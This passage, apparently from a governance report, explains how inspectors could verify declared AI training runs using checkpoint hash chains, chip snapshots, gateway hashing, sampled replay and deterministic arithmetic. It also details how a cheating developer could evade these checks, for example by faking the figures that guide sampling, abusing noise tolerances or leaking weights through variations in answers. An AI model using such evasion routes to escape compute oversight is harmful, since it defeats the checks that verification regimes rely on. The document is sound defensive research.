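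Another gap is that the segments don't have to join up. The scientist commits to a start and an end for each segment separately, so they could submit genuine segments from one run with the finished model from another. Comparing hashes is enough to close this gap. Each segment must end at the checkpoint where the next one starts, and the last must end at the submitted model.

Su and colleagues require the provider to commit to one ordered chain of checkpoints, so each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one. The first and last checkpoints must match the declared starting model and the returned model. The researchers tested their replay check on larger systems, including the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. Their setting is commercial, however. The starting model and the data are public, and the scheme does not keep files private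 when they are opened in an audit. Its main deterrent is a deposit that a cheating provider loses, which would not stop a state that badly wanted a forbidden model.

The *SciCheck* experiments support the replay step much better than the commitments. They left out the ledger and picked the segments at the start of each run instead of drawing them from later randomness. Picking early didn't affect the tested attacks, because none of them depended on which segments were chosen, but it would matter against a cheat who saw the choice and adapted to it.

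### Snapshots taken by the chips

These commitments fix only what the developer chooses to submit. Shavit wants each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, to take and log snapshots, which would add evidence from the hardware itself.

At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the slice of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the developer's own storage, and hashes the slice. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the inspector trusts. If it goes to a server, the chip signs it with a secret key to prove which chip it came from, and can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could swap in false weights just beforehand.

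An inspector who later finds the hash can demand the slice of the weights that produced it. Replaying the training from the nearest earlier checkpoint in the developer's transcript should then produce nearly the same values for that slice. AI inspectors can use a snapshot to test whether the declared record is complete, much as inspectors in the North Korean plan can name a suspicious location and ask whether it is on the committed list.

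Shavit's examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten days. With 10,000 chips, that is a thousand snapshots a day, or one every 86 seconds. Chips in a large run work in step, so if each snapshot held up all of them for one second, the run would take a little over 1 per cent longer. The snapshot rate also affects how many chips the inspector has to examine.

Different programs keep the weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware first has to find them. Shavit suggests recording the program alongside the snapshot so inspectors can later work out where the weights were. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only code that a trusted server has checked and signed.

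A harder problem is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then give assurance only about the chips the developer lets them monitor, which is a large concession in a scheme meant to catch hidden runs.

The inspector must also trust that the firmware is genuine. Chips would have to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hadn't signed, including old versions without logging, and the manufacturer would have to refuse to sign anything that doesn't log. These safeguards offer little assurance if the manufacturer is in the developer's country and might help it cheat. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, although Shavit expects most of these attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

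Finally, many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 and warned that governments might be unable to modify or even find many of the older ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chip logging was one to five years away, but thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips too. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need to be replaced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still presented the method as Shavit's proposal.

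### Hashing the traffic instead

Devices outside the chips could fix the record in a similar way without requiring new chips. Baker and colleagues favour taps on network cables partly because inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues set out a detailed design for a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some of them. The developer must then send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

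The gateway uses optical splitters, passive parts that divide the light in a fibre, to give each side its own copy of the signals it needs to check, so it doesn't rely on a processor that both sides have to trust. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered them on the way. Both see each hash at almost the same moment, so they can agree on when it was made.

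Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for data centres that serve users, but the same hashes could support a training record. Training data would enter through the gateway, and the finished model would leave through it. If the developer stored its checkpoints outside the tapped boundary, each one would get a dated hash as it left. Exchanges between chips during training wouldn't pass through the gateway, so a secret run could still take place inside, but the gateway is meant to make the results hard to take out.

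Some information could still get through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could hide about 40 megabits a second in small variations in its models' answers, enough to smuggle out the example model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights in under five days. Making the arithmetic more exactly repeatable would reduce this leak. Inspectors would also have to make sure the data centre had no other connection to the outside world. The gateway was only a design when they published it, and they expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

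## Choosing which chips and segments to check

Once the record is fixed, the inspector randomly selects the segments to replay. The inspector can use simple arithmetic to calculate the chance that these segments will expose a false record.

### How many segments to draw

Call a segment false if training from its first checkpoint on the declared data would not lead to its last one. If a fraction q of the segments is false, a segment drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − q. The chance that s draws all land on genuine segments is about (1 − q)ˢ, which gives the basic rule:

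chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

When 5 per cent of the segments are false, 59 draws give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. When 10 per cent are false, 29 draws are enough, as *SciCheck* also calculates. The true chance is slightly higher because the inspector never draws the same segment twice, so each genuine segment drawn raises the share of false ones among those left.

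The inspector needs far more draws when fewer segments are false. If ten segments in a transcript of 1,000 are false, a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one takes about 260 draws. If only one is false, it takes 950, which is nearly the whole run. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread falsehood but poor at catching isolated false segments, which can still matter a lot. In the example run, a developer could train on 15 billion tokens of undeclared text in a single segment, and 59 draws would miss it 94 per cent of the time.

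The rule also assumes that every replay gives the correct result. If replays caught only 80 per cent of the false segments drawn, the inspector would need 74 draws instead of 59. In one *SciCheck* test, the draw included a segment in which the forger had stopped training partway, and the run still passed.

False accusations are a bigger worry for a treaty than missed violations. If each honest segment had a 1 per cent chance of failing, an honest developer would fail at least one of 59 replays about 45 per cent of the time. Keeping the chance of a false accusation to 1 per cent across all 59 replays would require an error rate of about 1 in 6,000 per segment. Inspectors could repeat a failed replay several times before drawing conclusions, as Choi and colleagues suggest.

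### How many chips to inspect

Shavit uses the same reasoning for the chips that log snapshots, since one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips they must inspect in each round is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

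where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each round
- p is the chance of detection the inspectors want
- H is the size of run, in operations, above which the rules apply
- a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T is the number of days the run lasts
- C is the number of chips the developer owns
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs in a day
- Tₘ is the number of days between rounds, and so the longest that a finished run should go undetected.

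A run of H operations that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is the share of the developer's chips that took part. The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that a given participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the round. Their product is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence, and corresponds to q in the rule for segments. The factor Tₘ/T spreads the inspections over the rounds of a long run.

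A developer with 100,000 H100s might carry out a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, with inspection rounds every 30 days and each chip saving a snapshot every ten days on average. To finish in 30 days, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. About 95 per cent of those will have saved at least one snapshot, so inspecting a chip at random has a 3.6 per cent chance of finding evidence. A 90 per cent chance of detection therefore requires about 62 inspections a round, or 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771 a year, apparently because he used a slightly simpler approximation.

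The table below gives some of his 2023 figures for inspections per year. GPT-3 and PaLM were language models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two rows are projections for larger models.

| Run to catch | Operations | Developer with 100,000 chips | Developer with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
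| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

In all these figures, inspectors need about 2.4 inspections a year for every run of the given size that all the chips together could complete in a year. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 318 runs of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations a year, which is why that row lists 771 inspections.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations. Under those assumptions, monitoring would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

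This estimate dates from 2023 and assumes 10 million chips, more than five times his figure for the world's stock in 2022. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips and their speed, and shrinks as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the example run, 10 million chips would need only about 26 inspectors. With the estimate's original threshold, 100 million chips would need more than 2,300. An agreement that kept its threshold fixed would need more inspectors every year as companies bought more chips. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, which may force the threshold down and increase the number of inspectors further.

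The guarantee is also limited to runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold, because snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold don't prove a violation. Inspectors can extend it to smaller violations by using half the threshold in the formula, which doubles their work.

A developer can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips a run uses and how long it takes. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors get more rounds in which to find them. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance. However, several companies could each lend a few chips to a joint run, and inspectors would then have to treat the companies as one owner and use their combined chip total.

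The formula also assumes the number of chips is known. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that number by tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### How far apart to save checkpoints

Checkpoint spacing determines how much computing each draw requires. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the example run takes about 2.6 million chip-days instead of about a million. The table shows the computing needed to replay 59 segments at that rate.

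| Segments in the run | Chip-days to replay 59 | Time on 1,024 chips | Share of the run repeated | Checkpoint storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 154,000 | 150 days | 5.9% | 14,000 TB |
| 10,000 | 15,400 | 15 days | 0.59% | 140,000 TB |
| 100,000 | 1,540 | 1.5 days | 0.059% | 1.4 million TB |

A 150-day wait would be awkward for any agreement that calls for a verdict before the developer releases the model. Cutting the wait to a day and a half requires a hundred times as much storage. At $2 per chip-hour and early-2026 drive prices, storage and replay together cost the least with around 5,000 checkpoints. The total is then a little under $3 million, and the replays take about a month. The developer would normally pay for the drives and the inspector for the replays, so they would prefer different checkpoint spacings, and an agreement would have to specify one.

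Using shorter segments doesn't weaken the check against a lie that covers one continuous block of the run. If the block is 5 per cent of training, it makes up 50 of 1,000 segments or 5,000 of 100,000, and 59 draws are enough in either case.

When the cheating is scattered, however, checking long segments can take less compute. If a developer slips one forbidden batch into each of 1,000 long segments, every segment is false, so replaying any one of them could reveal the cheating and takes 2,600 chip-days. If the same run is divided into 100,000 segments, only 1 per cent are false, and the inspector needs 299 draws and about 7,800 chip-days for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. But a single bad batch is harder to distinguish from the rounding differences that build up over a long replay.

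Shorter segments also don't protect the weights, because each draw still opens a complete checkpoint. With 59 random draws, the chance of opening at least one checkpoint from the last tenth of training rises to 99.8 per cent.

### Random draws and the largest changes

The original proof-of-learning scheme, by Jia and colleagues, chose segments by a fixed rule. For each epoch, the verifier measured how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and replayed the few segments with the largest movements. Jia and colleagues expected honest training to change the weights in small steps, and thought a forger's shortcuts would be easiest to see where the weights moved furthest.

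Checking the largest weight changes covers a weakness of random sampling. Suppose a developer submits the first half of an honest run and then jumps to the weights of a model it trained in secret. Only one segment in 1,000 is false, but it could conceal an entire undeclared run. A random sample of 59 segments would include it about 6 per cent of the time. The jump would probably be one of the largest changes in the record, so a verifier who ranked the changes by size would check it early.

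The developer also knows that the verifier checks the segments with the largest weight changes, so it can put its false segments where the weights barely move. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, point out that checking a subset shows nothing about the rest unless the subset is representative, and that choosing segments only by the size of their weight changes does not ensure this.

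Ranking also requires more disclosure than a random draw. The verifier needs the distance between every pair of successive checkpoints, so it has to read all of them or trust the developer's figures. Shavit suggests that the developer could report the distances and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they match the hashed files.

Choi and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their inspector replays segments that look suspicious in tests of the whole record that need less computation, then adds some chosen at random. Replaying the random segments also shows how far the weights normally move in a segment. This matters if a developer has added forbidden data to every segment, because all the changes would then be larger and none would stand out. They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in only a few segments could still escape both checks.

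A draw can favour some parts of a run and still be unpredictable. If inspectors thought a developer was most likely to hide forbidden data in the last 1 per cent of training, 59 segments drawn uniformly at random would include any of that part only about 45 per cent of the time. The inspectors could instead announce that they will replay all ten segments in that part and draw the other 49 from the rest of the run. The developer would then know that the last ten segments will be checked, but not which earlier ones will be. *Trusting What You Cannot See* similarly suggests fitting checks on fine-tuning to the attack the client fears. To detect poisoned data, for example, the client need only check the part of the model that receives the input at each step.

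### ReplayAudit and the developer's own figures

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues tested a more elaborate mixture in their ReplayAudit system, which lets clients audit a company that fine-tunes a model for them. Fine-tuning runs are short, so the auditor draws single steps instead of long segments.

At each step, the company records hashes of the model's state before and after, the batch, the learning rate, the loss and the size of the weight change. It saves a full checkpoint every five steps. After the last step, the company seals all the records by publishing hashes of them, and the auditor then randomly selects what to check. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public service that releases them on a schedule, while the prototype generated its own after sealing.

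The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight change look, then draws about 80 per cent of the steps to check from the top 15 per cent of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, replays up to that step and compares every result with the sealed record. The auditor uses the ranking only to choose which steps to check. An unusual figure is not evidence of cheating if the replay reproduces it.

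In a trial with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, researchers planted three lies in a 100-step training run: a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update. In a single random draw of ten steps, the first seven passed and the eighth exposed the false weight change. The record listed the change as zero, but the replay measured 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two lies caught both, and a control with no planted lies passed.

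One random draw can't establish a detection rate, so most of the paper's rates are calculated. If the auditor draws ten of 200 steps uniformly at random, the chance of selecting a bad step is 5 per cent if there is one, 23 per cent if there are five and 41 per cent if there are ten. If only one step is bad, the auditor needs 180 draws for a 90 per cent chance of selecting it. The real chance of catching a lie can be higher, because the auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the target. In one case with five skipped updates, this raised the calculated chance from 23 to 55 per cent.

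The ranking shortened the search for some kinds of cheating and lengthened it for others. When the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, the ranking put three of the five in the top 15 per cent in every run. The auditor needed 19 draws for a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 without the ranking. Skipped updates left much less trace, and in two of the three runs none reached the top 15 per cent and the auditor needed 92 draws.

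To see how this affected how long an audit takes, the researchers timed complete audits on a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights and a run of 100 steps. They first calculated how many draws each method needed for a 90 per cent chance of selecting a planted error, then timed that many draws on an honest run.

| Cheating the audit was set up to find | Even draws | Guided draws | Median time, even draws | Median time, guided draws |
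|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s (49% less) |
| Quadrupled learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 62.5 s (67% less) |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s (38% more) |

In the first row, time fell by less than the number of draws did, because some work, such as loading the model, doesn't shrink with the sample, and targets close together can repeat the same steps. The savings are also a best case, because the researchers knew where the planted errors were when they chose the number of draws, which a real auditor would not. All the timings come from a single honest run.

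A state trying to deceive inspectors would also control the figures that guide the search. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the bad steps with smooth, ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps reached the top group, and guided sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for evenly random sampling. Replaying one of those steps would still have exposed the false figures, but the auditor was less likely to select it. For a treaty, it seems safer to make most draws evenly random and use the developer's figures only to choose additional ones.

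ReplayAudit also makes training slower. The auditor expects an exact match, so the company must use software that always does its arithmetic in the same order. With the larger model, this and the record-keeping added 13 to 50 per cent to the training time, depending on the length of the text. A 13 per cent increase in the example run would take about 350,000 chip-days, more than twice the computing needed to replay 59 long segments. The auditor also sees every checkpoint and batch it replays, as well as the reported figures for every step.

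Xia and colleagues also calculate how large a penalty must be to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. At 41 per cent, 1.45 times is enough. Penalties on that scale may deter a company but not a determined state, so treaty inspectors would need a higher chance of detection, and so more draws, than a commercial client would.

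## Re-running a segment and deciding whether it matches

Once the developer opens the files for the chosen segments, the inspector recomputes each segment and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint. Even a genuine record usually differs a little from the replay, so both sides need a rule for how much difference to accept.

### The replay step by step

The procedure has changed little since Jia and colleagues set it out for proof-of-learning:

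1. Check the opened files against their hashes and load the starting checkpoint, including the optimizer's state.
2. Fetch the batches that the transcript lists for this segment, in order, and check their hashes too.
3. Run the segment's k training steps with the settings recorded for each one.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded end checkpoint, and accept the segment if it is below a threshold.

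If the example run has a thousand segments, each covers 15 billion tokens. With batches of 10 million tokens, k is 1,500, and the replay takes about two and a half days on 1,024 chips.

### Why an honest replay differs

The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

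The order of addition can also change the result with the longer numbers that AI chips use. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in 32-bit arithmetic and round the total to 16 bits. One order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375.

Training consists mostly of sums like these, often with thousands of terms. A chip splits each sum among many small processors, and several things affect the order in which it combines their results:

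- **The type of chip.** Chips differ in how many processors and how much fast memory they have, so they divide the work differently.
- **The number of chips.** Dividing the model or the batch among more chips splits the sums in new places.
- **Timing.** Some programs add whichever partial result arrives first, so even two runs on the same chip can differ.
- **Software.** Libraries choose among several methods of multiplying matrices, sometimes after a quick speed test. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that a new driver can change the results of a program that nobody has edited.

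Fixing the order in which numbers are added doesn't always make the results match. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips from different makers also round differently inside the circuits that multiply low-precision matrices, so an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip can add the same numbers in the same order and get different results.

These differences start in the last digits but grow, because each step begins from the slightly altered weights from the previous step. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip by using the same software, seed and deterministic settings. When they switched to another type, the two runs' weights drifted further apart as training went on.

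### Measuring the difference

The reproduction error is the distance between the weights the replay reaches and the weights the developer recorded. It is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

This distance means little by itself, because some segments move the weights much further than others. Choi and colleagues therefore divide it by the average distance moved:

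normalised error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ ÷ ½(‖replayed end − start‖ + ‖recorded end − start‖)

If the replay moves the weights 10.2 units from the start, the recorded move is 10 units, and the two end points are 0.1 units apart, the normalised error is about 0.01, or 1 per cent. A perfect match scores 0. The highest possible score is 2, which a developer would get by submitting the starting checkpoint again as the end of the segment.

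The inspector then has to choose a threshold. Suppose honest replays of a segment usually score about 0.02 but occasionally reach 0.05, and a developer who secretly added forbidden data would score 0.04. With a threshold of 0.03, the inspector would catch this developer but sometimes accuse an honest one. Raising the threshold to 0.06 would prevent the false accusations but let the cheating pass. The inspector can avoid both errors only if honest replays always score lower than any false declaration that matters. Choi and colleagues define a segment as reproducible if its error stays under a chosen tolerance with high enough probability, but they leave the best way to set that tolerance to future work.

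### How Jia and colleagues set the threshold

Jia and colleagues tested replay on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are standard sets of 50,000 pictures each. Each run took 78,000 steps. They do not say which chips they used.

The proposed threshold lies between two distances an inspector can measure. The lower is the largest error in any honest replay. The upper is the distance between two models with the same design and dataset but different starting weights and batch orders, which averaged 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. The table gives the errors from honest replays of ResNet-20 as a share of that upper distance.

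| How they replayed ResNet-20's training | Largest error, as a share of the distance between unrelated models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from recorded weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run at once | 0.955 |
| The whole run at once, with deterministic settings | 0.569 |

A full honest replay produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch (390 steps) kept the replay error below 0.569, the error of the deterministic run, without reducing speed or accuracy. The deterministic settings slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and didn't reduce the replay error for ResNet-50.

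These limits leave plenty of room for a threshold, but the upper one is much too loose to catch a careful cheat. Suppose a short segment moves the weights by one unit and the threshold is five. The inspector would accept the unchanged starting weights as the recorded end, because they are only one unit from the replayed end. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the difference between the recorded and replayed ends by the distance moved. Jia and colleagues also suggest a much tighter threshold, the average size of a few ordinary training updates. Forgeries that stay within the chosen threshold can still pass.

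### Removing the noise

If honest replays matched exactly, the inspector could compare hashes, and nobody would have to agree on a threshold. Researchers have tried several ways to get exact matches.

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Results from different chips differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes the difference. But when a value is almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round it up and another down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a halfway point, and the auditor copies that direction where the two chips would otherwise round differently.

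This method produced identical weights for every pairing of three Nvidia chips (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The researchers trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up about 18 to 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 for ResNet-50, but the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of its entries per step.

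The log would be a serious burden in a large run. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the log took up about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for the example run would fill about 530,000 TB, nearly 40 times as much as a thousand checkpoints. A bigger model would have more outputs to log for each token. Training in 64-bit arithmetic would also lose the speed that developers gain from using lower-precision numbers.

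*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a log by fixing the order of the additions. Its software library, RepOps, lets a chip compute different entries of a matrix at the same time but adds up the terms of each entry one by one. This leaves some of the chip's processors idle, especially when the matrices are small. Training Llama-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, took 67 per cent longer with RepOps on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight version took 126 per cent longer on an A100 with more memory. All tests used 32-bit arithmetic on a single chip.

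Gensyn, which also worked on Verde, later made OPEN-1B's training exactly repeatable on different hardware. According to Rhyner and colleagues, training this way takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

Exact repetition adds much less overhead if the hardware and software stay the same. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its large language model, describes software that makes training deterministic from end to end with "minimal performance overhead". Yang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's closed matrix library, whose method varies with batch size. DeepSeek also gave each processor its own space for partial results in the backward pass and added those results in a fixed order.

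*DASH* (2026), a study of the attention layers in language models, reports a less favourable result: deterministic mode can cut speed by up to 37.9 per cent. Its scheduling method made the deterministic backward pass for these layers up to 1.28 times as fast. The study describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and DeepSeek values it for tracking down hardware and software faults. If developers already train this way for their own benefit, inspections add little further slowdown.

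Rhyner and colleagues went further in November 2026 and got exact matches between chips from different makers. Their system, CertiSum, works with MXFP4, a format that stores each value in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 values a shared scale. Products of such short numbers have few digits, so a 32-bit running total can often hold their sum without rounding, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The sum was exact for 99.2 per cent of the matrix results they examined. CertiSum uses a quick test to confirm that a result is exact, and recomputes it more carefully if the test fails. For calculations that would rarely pass, it uses slower, exact methods from the start.

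Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, came out identical over 200 training steps on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, and also when the work was divided among AMD chips in different ways. For three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, CertiSum made each step 11.8 to 60.5 per cent slower than ordinary 4-bit training with larger inputs, and up to 77.3 per cent slower with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, it was still faster than the 16-bit training used for comparison.

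### Allowing for the noise

The alternative is to measure how much honest replays differ and reject anything outside that range. OVIG, Su and colleagues' scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, does this with gradients instead of weights. The verifier replays a segment, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with the weights the replay produced and once with the weights recorded at the end of that segment. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the gradients should be too.

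The verifier compares the gradients one component at a time and sorts the differences by size. It then checks about two dozen points along the sorted list, such as the median and the 90th percentile, against a limit for each. A large change to a few weights shows up at the top of the list, whereas a single total could hide it.

Su and colleagues set the limits by replaying honest training on nine types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. They tripled these limits as a safety margin for most of their attack tests. The four models they used were Qwen3-4B for language, BERT-large for classifying text, ResNet-152 for classifying images and Stable Diffusion for generating images.

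| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,000 honest steps for each set-up, limits not tripled | At most 0.433% wrongly rejected |
| Tripled limits reused with other layers, input lengths or chips | At most 0.1% wrongly rejected |
| Tripled limits reused with another dataset | Up to 1.1% wrongly rejected |
| Simple cheating in 200 of 1,000 segments | None missed, no honest segment rejected |

The simple cheats included leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, training in lower precision and altering some of the input. The tests covered segments of 1 to 4,000 steps.

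Su and colleagues also simulated a cheat who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. With no check, this attack changed 86 per cent of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, but under OVIG it changed none. When the check instead measured the distance between weights, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from zero with one-step segments to 13 per cent with 100 steps and 100 per cent with 2,000. The limit on distance has to allow for honest drift, which leaves a cheat more room in a long segment.

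These are the best published results for replay with a tolerance, but the false rejection rates are too high for a treaty. An honest developer would fail at least one of 59 replays about 23 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.433 per cent per segment, and nearly 6 per cent of the time even at 0.1 per cent. Researchers would need about 18,000 honest replays with no rejections to show with 95 per cent confidence that a method meets a treaty's target of about 1 in 6,000 per segment.

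The limits also depend on honest calibration, which Su and colleagues assume. In a treaty, a developer might prefer noisy software because it would widen the range of results the inspector has to accept. The two sides would need to agree on the software and then calibrate together before the run. OVIG also leaves out attacks on the optimizer's state, which a hostile government could attempt.

### Replay at frontier scale

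Most of these experiments ran on one or a few chips at a time, with models between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth the size of the one in the example run.

| Method | Largest model in the training tests | What could change between the two runs | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | Type of Nvidia chip | 20–40% |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | Type of chip, one chip at a time | 67–374% |
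| Exact 4-bit sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion for exact matches, 14 billion for speed | Maker, number and arrangement of chips | 12–77% |
| Gradient limits (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion, with about 1 billion or fewer trained | Type and maker of chip | None for determinism |

The example run uses 10,000 chips, and an inspector might have 1,024. DeepSeek's results show that deterministic training is practical for a large developer, but repeating a run on the same system is easier than repeating it on about a tenth as many chips. With fewer chips, each one handles a larger share of the model or the batch, so the sums are split in different places. The communication software may also combine the chips' results in a different order, since the order depends on the number of chips, message size and network layout. Arun et al. and Srivastava et al. both leave training across many chips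 to future work.

A crash can cause the same problem within the original run. If a few machines fail and the developer carries on with the rest, the order of additions changes partway through. So the transcript has to record how the work was divided at every step, and the replay software has to reproduce that division or use a method whose result doesn't depend on it.

Low-precision arithmetic makes ordinary replays less exact. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four chips instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted words changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But their exact method relies on the numbers being this short, so the move to 4-bit training could eventually make replay easier. They have shown that the method works for 200 steps, while a segment of the example run has 1,500 and the whole run has 1.5 million.

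Much less is known about using a tolerance at frontier scale. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 with four A40 chips, so an inspector can't use their results to predict how far a trillion weights will drift over 1,500 steps on thousands of chips. A developer could measure this drift with fairly little extra compute by replaying a few of its own segments during a large run. Until someone publishes such measurements, any threshold for a frontier model would be a guess.

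### What should follow a failed match

A mismatch can have many innocent causes, such as a different driver, a missing setting or a faulty chip. The inspector should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, and the agreement should set out in advance how to do so.

The simplest response is to replay the segment several more times, as Choi and colleagues suggest. If the replays give similar results and the recorded weights are far from all of them, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But replaying only on one machine can give false confidence, because it may produce exactly the same result every time and still differ from what the developer's chips would produce. OVIG has several verifiers replay the segment independently and takes a majority vote. For a treaty, at least one replay should use the same type of chip, chip arrangement and software as the developer's original run.

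The inspector also needs to rule out software differences. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares two compiled programs for Nvidia or AMD chips and can prove they give identical results. They also reproduced the arithmetic of Nvidia's closed matrix library exactly on three recent chips, which could help an inspector who can't run the developer's version. Both tools cover individual operations, not a complete training system.

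If the two sides still disagree, they can look for the point where their calculations diverge. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer and the auditor compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find two successive checkpoints where the first matches and the second doesn't. A judge then needs to recompute only the stretch between those two, and can penalise the developer for cheating or the auditor for a false alarm. A developer who refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit.

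Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further. In each round, both sides re-run the disputed stretch and save more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints a round, they would find the disputed step in a 1,500-step segment in three rounds. The two sides then compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, to find the first one where they differ. If they used different inputs for that operation, the earlier hashes show whose inputs are wrong. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, a neutral referee recomputes that operation.

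The referee can break large operations into parts that need only tens of megabytes of memory, so it could settle a dispute between two governments while seeing only a small part of the model. But this works only if honest parties' calculations match exactly. With ordinary rounding differences, the two sides' results would differ from the first step, and the search would stop there without showing who was at fault.

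A confirmed error doesn't prove cheating, since a faulty chip may have produced a wrong result in the original run without anyone noticing. The inspector can look for a pattern by replaying more segments. A software difference should affect every segment that used the same version, while a brief hardware fault should affect only a step or two, with exact matches before and after. A developer could blame a hardware fault for a step in which it trained on forbidden data, so an agreement might limit the number of unexplained steps and require hardware logs for each one.

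## Why a record that replays correctly can still be false

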